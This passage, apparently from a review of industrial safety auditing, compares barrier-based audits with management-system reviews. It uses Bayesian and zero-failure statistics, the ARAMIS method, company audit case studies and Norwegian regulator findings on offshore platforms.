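(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ 0.775 = 0.613

The chance that the next barrier is sound is therefore

0.613 × 0.95 + 0.387 × 0.60 = 0.8145

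or about 81%. If the auditor finds the barrier unsound, the chance that the firm is well run falls to (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ 0.225, which is 11%. The chance that the next barrier is sound falls to about 64%.

The auditor learns more from finding an unsound barrier than a sound one, because even badly run firms have mostly sound barriers. A sound barrier is only 1.6 times as likely in a well-run firm as in a badly run one (95% against 60%), while an unsound barrier is eight times as likely in a badly run firm (40% against 5%). It would therefore take five sound barriers to outweigh one unsound barrier. If most barriers in both kinds of firm were unsound, the auditor could learn more from finding a sound one.

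The same calculation applies to a management-system review of policies alone. Suppose 95% of well-run firms pass, and 80% of badly run firms also pass because they have good documents. After a pass, the chance that the firm is well run is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, and the chance that a given barrier is sound is 79%.

| Result | Chance that the firm is well run | Chance that the next barrier is sound |
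|---|---|---|
| No audit yet | 50% | 77.5% |
| One sound barrier | 61% | 81% |
| Five sound barriers in a row | 91% | 92% |
| One unsound barrier | 11% | 64% |
| Policy review passed | 54% | 79% |
| Policy review failed | 20% | 67% |

With these numbers the barrier audit does slightly better, but passing either one changes the estimate only a little. The comparison depends mainly on how often badly run firms can pass the policy review. If only 60% of them could, the review would be exactly as informative about other barriers as the barrier audit. If only half could, a pass would raise the estimate to 83%, and the review would be better. People who distrust policy reviews generally believe that a badly run firm can easily produce good paperwork. Finding out whether they are right would take evidence from real audits.

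The auditor also learns about the audited barrier itself, an advantage of the barrier audit that the table leaves out. Even if the auditor overlooks the problem in 30% of unsound barriers, a pass raises the chance that the audited barrier is sound from 77.5% to 92%. The chance that the next barrier is sound rises only to 80%.

The inference assumes that firms differ in the share of their barriers that are sound. If 77.5% of barriers were sound at every firm, the auditor would learn nothing about the second barrier from the first. If the share were 99% at well-run firms and 20% at badly run ones, finding one barrier sound would raise the estimated chance that the next is sound from about 60% to 86%.

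SINTEF's field data give some support for large differences between installations. Hauge and colleagues estimated beta-factors for shutdown valves that ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one installation, every dangerous fire-damper failure that automatic checks had missed was part of a common-cause event, while some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment. The researchers also note that failure rates for most equipment vary significantly between facilities. Small numbers, design and weather will explain part of the spread, and auditors should not confuse these with good or bad management. The European risk-assessment method ARAMIS also assumes that a barrier's reliability depends on the quality of management, and adjusts its estimates accordingly.

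Barriers within one firm are also similar only to a degree. A company may maintain its valves well but run poor drills. A sound valve is then good evidence about its other valves and weak evidence about its operators.

### How the auditor chooses the barrier

The calculation for a randomly chosen barrier no longer works if the auditor chooses the barrier for a reason or the firm knows the choice in advance. Auditors often choose based on risk. *Dynamic Barrier Management* (Pitblado, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring a barrier's importance by how many times greater the risk would be if the barrier failed completely. If a barrier normally fails 10% of the time, losing it makes an accident along its path ten times as likely.

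The effect on the whole site depends on how many paths the barrier protects. Suppose a site has 100 equally risky paths, and losing the barrier makes each path it protects ten times as risky. The total risk rises by 9% if the barrier protects one path, and tenfold if it protects all 100. Pitblado and colleagues point out that mitigation barriers often protect many paths, because the same gas detection and fire protection serve many different leaks. Other barriers may also depend on them. If gas detection fails, someone has to start shutdown, pressure relief and ignition control by hand, which is too slow in a serious leak. Gas detection would therefore be a sensible first choice for an audit.

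The ranking is less certain for prevention barriers. Risk models use generic failure data, which Pitblado and colleagues consider better suited to mitigation barriers. They therefore propose estimating the importance of prevention barriers partly from expert rankings.

A barrier that everyone knows to be critical is probably in better condition than the rest, so a pass is good news about a large part of the site's risk but weaker evidence about everything else. Suppose the critical barrier is sound in 99% of well-run firms and 85% of badly run ones. A pass then raises the chance that an ordinary barrier is sound only to 79%, the same as after the policy review, while a failure lowers it to 62%, because a well-run firm almost never lets the critical barrier deteriorate.

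An auditor can also deliberately choose a barrier that is likely to have problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, advises inspectors to choose systems that engineers have modified heavily. A pass then gives more reassurance about the other barriers, while a failure is less alarming because even a well-run firm may struggle with such a system.

If the barrier is chosen at random, neither the auditor nor the firm can steer the choice. But Pitblado and colleagues estimate that the bow-ties for a facility may contain more than 500 barriers, although many are repeats, so a single random draw could easily pick a minor one. The auditor could instead draw at random from a short list of the most important barriers, and the result would then support conclusions about that list. Neither kind of draw can pick a barrier that the firm forgot to include in its bow-ties.

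Announcing the choice gives the firm time to prepare. Suppose well-run and badly run firms both use the notice to repair three quarters of the faults in the chosen barrier. The auditor will then find that barrier sound in almost 99% of well-run firms and 90% of badly run ones, and a pass raises the estimate for other barriers by less than one percentage point. If firms could repair every fault in time, the chosen barrier would be sound, though perhaps only for a while, and a pass would provide no information about the other barriers.

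| Choice of barrier | Sound in well-run firms | Sound in badly run firms | Next ordinary barrier sound, after a pass | Next ordinary barrier sound, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no notice | 95% | 60% | 81% | 64% |
| Most critical barrier | 99% | 85% | 79% | 62% |
| Heavily modified barrier | 80% | 30% | 85% | 68% |
| Random, with notice | 98.75% | 90% | 78% | 64% |

In this example, a failure after notice is as informative as a failure without it, because notice reduces the number of faults by the same proportion in both kinds of firm. The auditor can limit the effect of notice by announcing the visit but not which barrier will be audited. Old records also help, because a firm with a week's notice can clean a detector but can't produce three years of missing test results without falsifying them.

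### How many tests it takes

So far the auditor has been able to judge a barrier's soundness, but when a barrier should rarely fail, tests alone provide less evidence that it is sound than people tend to expect. The gas shutdown that fails in 7.8% of leaks would still pass ten realistic tests in a row 44% of the time.

Suppose a barrier fails a test with probability *p* and the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a medical paper, derives the same limit for patients who suffer no adverse events. For 300 tests without a failure, the result is

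*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the barrier fails less than about 1% of the time. More exactly, a barrier with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases and have not yet seen a particular complication. With fewer cases, the exact formula is better.

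| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A plant that tests its gas shutdown twice a year has ten results after five years. If the shutdown passes all ten tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. At two tests a year, it would take 150 years to reach 300 tests.

Companies can pool results from similar equipment, but evidence still accumulates slowly. Øien and colleagues give an example with 30 shutdown valves, where the design data give a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours for each valve. Technicians test the valves once a year, so a hidden fault lasts half a year on average, and each valve should be unavailable about 0.44% of the time, which meets the company's requirement of less than 1%. Across all 30 valves, the company should expect only about one dangerous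 failure in four years.

In the example, the company sees six failures in three years. Combining this experience with the design data gives a rate of four failures per million hours. At that rate, the valves are unavailable about 1.8% of the time, which does not meet the requirement, and the company needed years to find this out. Testing every six months would bring the figure back to about 0.9%, because faults would stay hidden for half as long. If the failure rate were higher still, the company might have to redesign the valves.

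Pooling also makes the assumption of independence harder to defend. In an extreme case, 300 tests might cover 30 groups of ten valves that always pass or fail together. The auditor then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Tests also cannot show how a barrier will perform in conditions they did not cover, however many are run. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where all the emergency shutdown valves on the risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, closed in normal operation but would not close at low pressure, as they were supposed to. Repeated closures in normal operation would have suggested that the valves worked, but the company had to overhaul all of them.

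Test records may be incomplete as well. When Øien and colleagues compared one set of automatic test reports with all the failure reports for the same shutdown valves, the test reports contained only about half of the failures. The rest were found during normal use. An auditor should therefore read the repair history before trusting a clean test record.

Evidence from elsewhere can fill part of the gap. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses using prior knowledge when nobody has seen a failure. Suppose earlier experience with similar valves counts as 100 clean tests, which gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the chance of failure. Ten clean tests at this plant lower that limit only to 2.7%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier valves, so the auditor may do better to check that this plant's valves are similar to them and are used and maintained in the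 same way.

The limits are most severe for software with very demanding safety targets. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, it would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level. Writing several versions of a program separately does not avoid the problem, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which experiments cannot establish either.

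Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports somewhat stronger claims than tests alone but still cannot show that a system meets the highest targets. For a less demanding target, such as one failure in 100 demands, a few hundred realistic and independent tests can be enough, if people can test the system that often.

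## Trials and surveys of barrier-based audit methods

British offshore inspectors found in the early 1990s that badly run projects can produce good paperwork. Blackmore and Shannon (1995), in *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing*, describe two North Sea construction projects. One had complete quality records for a fire detection system that was missing, and the other had them for relief-line isolation valves that workers had fitted upside down. Those valves also sent signals to the emergency shutdown system, which had a full set of proof-test records although it could not work.

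Training records can mislead in the same way. At another company, the records showed that a shift team was fully trained to operate a gas turbine. But the team had taken the course the morning after a night shift, had been too tired to absorb it, and was not ready to run the turbine.

These cases show that good records can hide a useless barrier, but Blackmore and Shannon don't say how often they do.

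### The British offshore audit

Blackmore and Shannon worked for the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, which had carried out about 20 corporate audits in three years to find out whether senior managers controlled the risks on their installations. Its auditors took the main risks from the safety case, the document in which an operator sets out its hazards and how it controls them. For each priority, such as gas production, they listed the human errors that could lead to an accident. They then looked for evidence at the worksite and asked why things were as they were, going up one level of management at a time.

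For example, an auditor may find that workers are ignoring the permit-to-work system, which requires written authorisation for hazardous jobs. Local managers can correct this. If nobody trained the workers, middle managers also have a problem. If senior managers cut the training budget and disbanded the training department, they have to solve it.

In the main case study, auditors visited a multinational with several major-hazard installations in the North Sea. They found that workers were using permits incorrectly and had left the ends of hydrocarbon sample points open. Nobody controlled emergency shutdown overrides or the valves that were supposed to stay locked. The auditors traced these faults to a reorganisation in which the company had lost core skills. The offshore production managers were new and had received no training, though they had asked for it. The staff were nevertheless open,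 enthusiastic and committed to safety, so an attitude survey might have given a good result.

The company's internal audits had been showing high compliance. Its managers had used a commercial audit system for years and were sceptical of the regulator's findings, but they carried out their own review. They then replaced their whole approach to auditing with one like the regulator's.

This method is only partly an end-to-end barrier audit. The auditors followed a risk from the worksite to the boardroom, but they largely took the design for granted and examined equipment only when it helped them investigate the management system. They could therefore have missed a gas detector that had been in the wrong place since construction. The method also had no fixed format, so it relied heavily on the auditors' judgement. They tried to guard against mistakes by debating their findings with managers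 at each level.

Martin Anderson of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory worked on a related method, which links a broad overview of a site's management to the events that start accidents. After a desktop trial, he reported "considerable success" at one major-hazard site and suggested changes before a third trial. The result is encouraging, but Anderson was assessing a method he had helped develop.

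### How ARAMIS turns an audit into a failure rate

The European Union funded a more ambitious attempt called ARAMIS, the Accidental Risk Assessment Methodology for Industries. According to Debray and Salvi (2005), the three-year project started in January 2002 and involved 15 partners from 10 countries. The partners designed the methodology for sites under the Seveso Directive, the EU's law on major chemical hazards.

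ARAMIS analysts first draw bow-ties for all the major accidents that could happen if no barrier worked. This is sensible because a team that trusts its relief valve might otherwise leave out the accident that the valve prevents. The analysts then add the barriers that the site actually has and select reference scenarios for the risk assessment. *Application To A Case Study Of The Aramis Methodology* reports that these steps proved consistent and workable in trials at five European companies. The main difficulty was a lack of reliable data on how often accidents start and how well safety systems perform.

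The analysts also sort the barriers into 11 types, as Duijm (2017) explains in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*. The types differ in whether hardware, software or people detect the danger, diagnose it and act. A relief valve does all three with hardware, while firefighters improvising in an unexpected emergency must do almost all of the work themselves.

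Auditors then examine eight management issues, using the method in *The development of an audit technique* (Guldenmund, Hale and colleagues, 2006). They rate each issue from 0%, if it meets none of its requirements, to 100%, if it works perfectly. Each issue has a weight for each group of barriers. The table leaves out temporary barriers, whose weights mostly lie between those for hardware and those for trained human responses.

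| Management issue | Hardware | Trained or rule-based human response | Improvised human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| Staffing and availability | 0% | 58% | 87% |
| Competence | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| Commitment and handling of conflicts | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| Communication and coordination | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Procedures, rules and goals | 0% | 18% | 40% |
| Purchase, construction and installation | 43% | 0% | 0% |
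| Inspection, maintenance and replacement | 17% | 0% | 0% |

If these weights are roughly right, an auditor who spends most of an audit on written procedures is examining one of the less important influences on human barriers. Staffing, competence and communication all have much larger weights. For hardware, installation has a larger weight than maintenance, which fits the case of the upside-down valves.

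To calculate the effect on a barrier, analysts multiply each issue's weight by the amount its rating falls short of 100%, and add up the results. If the total is *D*, the barrier's probability of failure on demand is

*P*(in operation) = *P*(as designed)^(1 − *D*)

Duijm applies this to a chemical reactor that could overheat and burst. Its relief valve should fail on 0.1% of demands. Auditors rate installation at 100% and maintenance at 80%, so *D* is 0.17 × 0.20, or 0.034. The valve's failure rate is then

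0.001^0.966 = 0.00127

which is only about a quarter higher. Another barrier, adding water to the reactor, should fail 2% of the time. It appears to depend on an operator, so the ratings for culture, competence, commitment, communication and procedures all affect it. These range from 75% to 86%, and the failure rate rises to about 6%. With all the barriers adjusted in this way, the expected frequency of a burst vessel doubles, from about once in 12 million years to once in 6 million.

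The formula gives odd results when ratings are low. In the next table, each barrier is expected to fail on 1% of demands, and auditors have given the site the same rating on every issue.

| Rating on every issue | Hardware fails | Trained or rule-based human response fails | Improvised human response fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 8.6% | 30% |
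| 60% | 3.0% | 73% | More than 100% |

A probability can't exceed 100%, so analysts would have to cap the result for a badly run site. The effect on hardware also looks too small. If a site scored zero on inspection, maintenance and replacement but did everything else perfectly, its failure rate would rise only from 1% to 2.2%. A shutdown valve that nobody maintained would probably fail more often than that.

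The ratings themselves are also a problem. The paper *Delivery systems* notes that assessors often measure the quality of a safety management system on an ordinal scale, which ranks sites without showing how far apart they are. ARAMIS uses its ratings in arithmetic, which is valid only if the step from 80% to 90% means the same at every site.

### What the ARAMIS trials could establish

*Development Of Barrier-oriented Audit Protocols And Safety Culture Questionnaires* (Duijm, Andersen and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial of the audit and a safety culture questionnaire at a few Dutch and Danish sites. A trial of this size can show that auditors are able to use the method and that staff understand the questions, but not that barriers at a site rated 80% fail as often as the formula predicts. To check that, researchers would need test results for many barriers at sites with different ratings.

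They would also need to know whether two teams would give the same site the same rating. A ten-point difference can triple the calculated failure rate of a human barrier, as the table shows. Finland's safety regulator, Tukes, has faced a similar problem with the scores its inspectors give companies. Kaisa Kotisalo, who studied the scoring system, called for a guide for the inspectors and expected test inspections to bring their scores closer together.

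The ARAMIS audit is a hybrid of the two approaches. It starts with real scenarios and barriers, so an auditor can ask who taught the night operator to add water when the mixer stops, rather than whether the site manages competence. But auditors don't examine parts of the management system that support none of the chosen barriers. The audit also produces a rating for a whole management process, which analysts then apply to every barrier of the relevant type.

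Duijm explains that any audit of a management system consists of spot checks, and that the ARAMIS team wanted to generalize from these to all the barriers. But a single rating is misleading if a company trains its control-room operators well and its maintenance crews badly.

Duijm has since extended his software to display individual measures beside each barrier, because these are more useful to analysts at industrial companies than the general management issues the measures belong to. These analysts know which inspection plan covers which valve and which course prepares which operator, and they find it easy to link each measure to its barrier. They may also need to show the authorities that the measures exist.

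It can also show the measures that prevent an accident from starting, which Duijm considers just as important. In his reactor example, the mixer fails about once in 48 years whether the site's management is perfect or mediocre. In reality, a site that neglects its barriers may well neglect its mixer too. The barriers would then be needed more often and fail more often, and the risk would more than double.

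### Management faults that affect several barriers

In *Modelling of Safety Barriers Including Human and Organisational Factors*, Markert, Duijm and Thommesen (2013) try to remove another limitation of ARAMIS. They point out that the method raises each barrier's failure rate separately and then treats the failures as independent, so it misses common causes in management, such as a staff shortage that leaves too little time to operate two successive barriers. They cite the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India as an accident in which safety management deteriorated throughout the organisation.

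One proposal is to ask staff what share of a barrier's failures comes from each cause. In the example given, a barrier fails on 10% of demands. Half of the failures are random, 30% come from poor instruction of operators, 15% from bad procedures and 5% from the design of the controls. Staff then estimate how likely a similar barrier would be to fail because of a bad procedure if this one did.

If the second barrier fails on 5% of demands and the failures are independent, both barriers would fail on 0.5% of demands. When Markert and colleagues allow for the chance that the same management process produced bad procedures for both, the figure rises to 0.5244%, a relative increase of about 5%. The increase is small because procedures cause only a minority of the failures and the example includes just one shared process. Including the other shared processes would raise the figure further.

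The numbers are invented, and staff could easily misjudge them. Still, the question about a similar barrier is much like the one SINTEF's reviewers asked about systematic failures, and an auditor could check the answer against the other barrier's procedure.

### Five days at a Unilever factory

Wolters Kluwer sells software for barrier-based auditing. Its *Barrier based auditing* contrasts the method with traditional audits, which examine a category chosen from a list. It argues that the quality of a safety management system is defined by the quality of its barriers, and that relying on barriers that are inadequate in practice can be dangerous. The warning is reasonable, but the definition is too narrow, because a management system also has to keep normal operation safe, as Norwegian regulation requires, so that the plant seldom needs its barriers.

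The audits that the consultancy ERM carries out with Unilever are the best-documented commercial example. Unilever makes food, detergents and cosmetics, but some of its factories use ammonia for refrigeration, flammable gas in aerosols or sulphur trioxide in detergent production. After accidents at other companies, its board became concerned about similar hazards. Unilever ranked its sites by how much dangerous material they held and by factors such as equipment age and past incidents. It often included sites well below the legal thresholds. Its threshold for ammonia refrigeration was 4.5 tonnes, compared with 50 tonnes under the Seveso Directive.

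Anderson and colleagues set out how the auditors spend their five days:

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange information with the site and walk round the plant |
| 2 | Correct the draft bow-ties with site staff and discuss how strong the barriers are |
| 3 and 4 | Review the management-system elements through interviews and records, and test whether the claimed barriers exist and how strong they are |
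| 5 | Present and discuss the findings |

The schedule leaves little time to examine anything in detail. Unilever's standard has twenty elements, so an auditor who covered all of them in two eight-hour days would have 48 minutes for each, including the work on barriers. A team can divide the elements, but it is still unlikely to trace many barriers back to their design calculations.

Holding the workshop on the second day has an advantage that Anderson and colleagues don't mention. Staff learn which barriers interest the auditors only a day or so before the checks, so they have little time for repairs. But the auditors test barriers from a diagram they helped draw, so they are unlikely to notice a scenario that both they and the staff forgot.

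Anderson and colleagues say that the bow-ties help staff to understand why the auditors ask each question, and that the week also serves as training. Unilever calls it a "technical visit" because it involves more than auditing. These benefits are plausible, but four of the five authors worked for ERM, which sells the service, and the fifth worked for Unilever, which bought it. Anderson and colleagues don't report how many defects the audits found or whether barriers improved afterwards. Unilever was planning return visits to check whether sites had dealt with the findings, and those could provide some of this evidence.

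### What auditors think of their audits

Auditors might be expected to know whether superficial audits are a widespread problem, and Allford (2015), in *Internal auditing of process safety*, asked them in an online survey in August and September 2014. He sent about 300 invitations and received 82 responses (about 27%), though some respondents skipped questions. Nearly all worked for multinationals, and about three quarters managed audit programmes or belonged to audit teams. Only 10% were auditees.

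About 75% of respondents said their companies ran dedicated process-safety audits, while the rest covered process safety in general audits of safety, health and environment. Most said their auditors inspected safety-critical equipment and observed safety-critical work as well as reading documents. Surprise or short-notice audits were less common. About two thirds asked sites to assess themselves before the audit. Allford also reports an anecdote from an industry meeting that sites with high opinions of themselves tend to do worse in the audit.

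Respondents also scored possible obstacles to a successful audit from 1 to 5. The top score went most often to lack of commitment from senior managers, lack of competent auditors, too many audits, shallow audits and no budget for acting on the findings. A company could address the complaints about too many audits and shallow ones together by replacing several brief audits with a longer one. However, many respondents considered even these obstacles fairly minor, and most of those who added comments had confidence in their audits.

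This confidence is weak evidence that the audits work. Most of the respondents were judging their own profession, and nearly three quarters of the people invited did not reply. A large majority of the respondents' companies tracked whether sites had completed the actions from an audit, but a site can complete them all even if the audit missed its most dangerous fault. Only about 30% of the companies analysed the root causes of the findings.

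The survey did not ask respondents to compare audits of barriers with audits by management element. But when Allford asked them for future research questions, their suggestions included how to choose audit topics from an assessment of barrier quality, and whether internal audit scores correlate with safety performance. The profession evidently considered both questions open.

### Competence and barriers in lifting work

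Li's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Systematic and Quantitative Approach to Safety Management* (2019), investigated whether better management of competence goes with better barriers, which is one of the links that ARAMIS assumes. The thesis treats competence as something that a company delivers to a barrier through a series of steps, just as a maintenance department delivers a working valve.

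Li studied lifting operations, where a crane might drop its load, and used a bow-tie to identify the barriers and the competence each one needed. Li then collected data on competence and barrier performance through a survey carried out mostly in China, reduced the survey questions to a few main factors, and used regression to relate those factors to barrier performance. Both operational competence (the skills of the people doing the lifting) and managerial competence were statistically related to the combined performance of the barriers.

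This supports the idea that auditors can learn something about barriers by examining how a company manages competence. The link may be weaker than it looks, because the same survey measured both competence management and barriers. People who think well of their employer may rate its training and its barriers highly even if one has no effect on the other. Independent tests of the barriers would have been stronger evidence. Li also describes current quantitative analysis of safety management as "still rough" and asks whether the results hold in other scenarios and industries.

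Li's review of the field also helps to explain why management-system reviews are difficult. Many companies run several formal management systems with overlapping documents, and auditors have little time to judge them. Li compared the elements of a standard model with those of 43 other safety management systems and found that the systems emphasised different things. Two reviews of "the management system" may therefore examine rather different subjects.

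### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison in which both kinds of audit examined the same sites. The British case study comes closest, because the regulator's auditors found serious faults after the company's own audits had reported high compliance. But the regulator's team was also independent of the company and had legal powers, so it might have found the same faults with a conventional checklist. Blackmore and Shannon also chose the case to illustrate their method, so they had little reason to choose a visit that found nothing new.

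In a fair comparison, two equally experienced teams would visit each site for the same number of hours. One would follow a barrier drawn at random from a short list of the most important ones, and the other would review the management system. Neither would see the other's findings. The organisers would decide at random which team went first, because staff might repair faults after the first visit. Both teams would have to report immediate dangers at once but would withhold their other findings until after the second visit.

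The organisers would also need an independent way to find out which team was right. Each team would estimate the chance that each of, say, 20 barriers neither had examined met its performance requirements, and a third team would then test those barriers as realistically as possible. The accuracy of these predictions would be a better measure than major accidents, which are too rare, or the number of findings, which would be misleading because a review can produce dozens of minor findings about forms while a barrier audit may produce a single finding that the shutdown does not work. At some sites, two teams should use the same method, to show how much of the difference between teams' results comes from the auditors rather than the method.

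Such a study would have to be large. Suppose every site has one serious fault, which only the barrier audit finds at 30% of sites and only the management-system review finds at 10%. Researchers would need nearly 80 sites for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, ARAMIS tested its scenario methods at five companies.

A multinational with an existing audit programme could run a simpler version. Unilever, for example, could have chosen at random which sites received a bow-tie audit and which received a conventional audit of the same length, then tested a sample of barriers at every site on the return visits. This would show which kind of audit led to better barriers, though not which team had the more accurate picture of a site. The trial would probably need more sites, because the two groups would differ by chance, but no factory would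 have to host two audits.

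## What regulators' inspections and barrier tests have found

Regulators inspect far more sites than any researcher could, and they publish much of what they find. Their records show what kinds of faults inspectors find when they check barriers in the plant itself and, in at least one case, what happened after inspectors looked only at the management system. The records can't replace a controlled comparison of audit methods, because inspectors choose where to go and what to examine.

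### Equipment and management faults on the same rig

PSA began an audit of the drilling rig Songa Dee with an onshore meeting in October 2013. A team of four finished the work on the rig from 28 to 30 January 2014, according to *Tilsyn med styring av storulykkesrisiko og system for håndtering av barrierer* (2014) by Petroleumstilsynet, as PSA was called in Norwegian. The auditors examined how well managers and staff understood major accident risk and barriers, as well as the strategies and performance standards meant to keep the barriers working.

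Havtil lists seven findings, which fall into two groups:

| | Equipment | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conformities (breaches of the regulations) | Overpressure in the living quarters | Risk and barrier management; the maintenance management system |
| Improvement points (lesser or less certain weaknesses) | CO2 firefighting system; manual dampers and gas detection | Governing documents; follow-up after incidents |

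Rigs keep the air pressure in the living quarters slightly above the pressure outside so that leaking gas can't drift in, and dampers close the ventilation ducts for the same reason. Auditors would have had little chance of finding faults in either by reading documents alone, and they would have missed how the company followed up incidents if they had only inspected equipment. The weak maintenance system may have caused some of the equipment faults, but finding both on one rig doesn't show that it did.

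A more recent audit, which Havtil reported in 2026, started from the equipment. It examined the ventilation and exhaust systems on Edvard Grieg, a platform operated by Aker BP. A fault in these systems could let a gas leak ignite. The auditors identified eight non-conformities. Some concerned the hardware, including inadequate ventilation and inadequate control of ignition sources. Others concerned tasks such as classifying, labelling and maintaining the equipment. Havtil also wanted better fire-damper tests and better drills for the operational barrier elements, the actions that people must take. By examining one type of system, the auditors covered most of the subjects of a management-system review, but only as they affected that system.

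Auditors can also find a barrier fault while reviewing how a company manages a project. From April to July 2026, Havtil (2026) examined how Equinor was managing its Fram Sør development from its early phase. The only non-conformity was a lack of independence between the process safety system and the process control system. If the two share a component, one fault could both cause a dangerous pressure rise and disable the shutdown that should stop it. Havtil also noted deficiencies in the independence of the emergency shutdown system at Okea's Brage field. Routine tests could easily miss such problems, as they could other common causes of failure.

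Repeated faults on floating facilities, which also concerned stability and watertight integrity, prompted Havtil's 2026 report on maritime barriers. Havtil's response includes a training model that should help operational staff understand how their decisions affect a barrier when time is short. It is too early to know whether this will reduce repeated findings.

### The gas leak after a system audit

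*The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* (2019), by Norway's national auditors, combined a broad review of PSA's work with four case studies, covering mainly 2013 to 2017. It concluded that PSA's supervision in the four cases had a limited effect on how companies managed safety.

Mongstad, an onshore facility run by Equinor, is the case that bears most directly on the choice of audit method. PSA knew that Mongstad had recurring gas leaks, some serious, and a large maintenance backlog. But when PSA audited maintenance there in 2016, it reviewed the management system without checking the condition of the plant. Later that year Mongstad had a serious gas leak, and investigators found that several breaches of the regulations had contributed directly to it. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway called PSA's choice "reprehensible", the mildest of its four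 grades of criticism.

The management-system review missed something important in this case, but that doesn't prove a barrier audit would have prevented the leak. Equinor knew more about the problems than it told PSA during the audit. Inspectors walking through a large plant could also have missed the equipment that later leaked. The Auditor General claims only that PSA would have been more likely to discover serious problems if it had chosen its methods according to the risk.

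Detecting a breach also did not ensure that it was fixed. PSA found several breaches of the maintenance rules at Mongstad between 2010 and 2012, but it trusted Equinor to fix them and did not check that it did. Equinor had not corrected all of them by the time of the leak, and it had also cut the maintenance budget. A second Mongstad case, a cybersecurity incident in 2014, involved weaknesses that PSA had failed to identify.

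At Goliat, an oil platform operated by Eni, PSA's inspectors repeatedly found the same serious faults, including poor control of ignition sources, meaning equipment that could set fire to leaking gas. Eni claimed to have corrected these faults when it had not. In January 2016 PSA allowed the platform to start up on condition that Eni met certain requirements, including control of ignition sources. PSA then accepted a presentation at a meeting instead of asking for documentation. Equinor, a partner in the field, had reviewed the platform at PSA's request and found great uncertainty about how much work remained on ignition sources. Equinor's report became available only after PSA had consented to the start-up, and PSA did not ask to see it.

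PSA ordered Eni to stop production in autumn 2017, about a year and a half after start-up. The order followed an inspection prompted by a report of concern about the electrical system. PSA did not suspend operations at any other time in the period, and it never used fines. This time, it checked the repairs before allowing Eni to resume production.

The third case was a 2016 incident on the drilling rig Songa Endurance, one of five serious incidents since 2004 with many of the same underlying causes. Equinor was the operator in these incidents. After incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2016, PSA ordered Equinor to work out why its earlier measures had failed. The Auditor General found that PSA had relied too much on Equinor's plans and had not done enough to check whether Equinor carried them out.

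Despite its criticisms, the Auditor General found that PSA usually followed up reported incidents well in all the case studies, including the gas plant at Nyhamna.

Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible, replied that the four cases involved particularly demanding projects and did not represent PSA's work as a whole. She defended supervision at the level of management systems, arguing that oil companies have ample resources and should be accountable for their own safety. She accepted that PSA might sometimes need to use sanctions more clearly and make risk-based checks that companies had complied. The Auditor General answered that it had chosen facilities with a particular need for supervision, and that PSA had followed them more closely than usual.

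Both points are fair, and four difficult cases can't be used to estimate how often PSA's audits fail. Still, they show that repeated audits can leave a fault uncorrected when a regulator accepts the company's word that it has done the work.

Havtil has since audited such claims directly. On 2 December 2025, it visited Macro Offshore to check whether the company had corrected breaches in its management of barriers and maintenance on the Haven unit, as it had said it would. The auditors found non-conformities in barriers, maintenance and the company's handling of non-conformities. A week earlier, Havtil had found that the company was not adequately testing the sprinkler system on Haven's lifeboats. The trade magazine Offshore reports that Havtil also issued an order about Haven's working environment, after concluding that Macro Offshore had not done enough about earlier findings.

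### Counting failed barrier tests

Technicians test barriers much more often than inspectors visit. In Norway, companies report their test results to the regulator for RNNP, an annual report on the level of risk in the petroleum industry. According to Petroleumstilsynet's *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet*, RNNP dates from 1999–2000 and is meant to measure the effect of the industry's safety work as a whole. The results cover barrier elements such as gas detectors and shutdown valves. For each type of element, the failure fraction is the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests.

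The failure fractions from different platforms can be combined in more than one way. Suppose one platform tests its gas detectors 1,000 times with 10 failures (1%), and another tests them 50 times with 5 failures (10%). Pooling all the tests gives 15 ÷ 1,050, or 1.4%, which describes a typical test. Averaging the two platforms' fractions gives 5.5%, which weights the platforms equally. A reader who saw only the 1.4% would not know that one platform had a serious problem. The 10% is itself uncertain, because 5 failures in 50 tests are reasonably compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

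The fractions also describe separate pieces of equipment, not the whole chain from detection to action.

The test logs may be incomplete. *Maintaining Safe Operations*, by Knudsen, El Halimi and colleagues, describes a joint audit that the offshore regulators of six North Sea countries published in 2018. The regulators found that when a barrier failed in use rather than in a test, some companies recorded only a repair order, so the failure never reached the test log. SINTEF's researchers had found the same problem with shutdown valves. A failure fraction calculated from such a log would understate how often the barrier fails.

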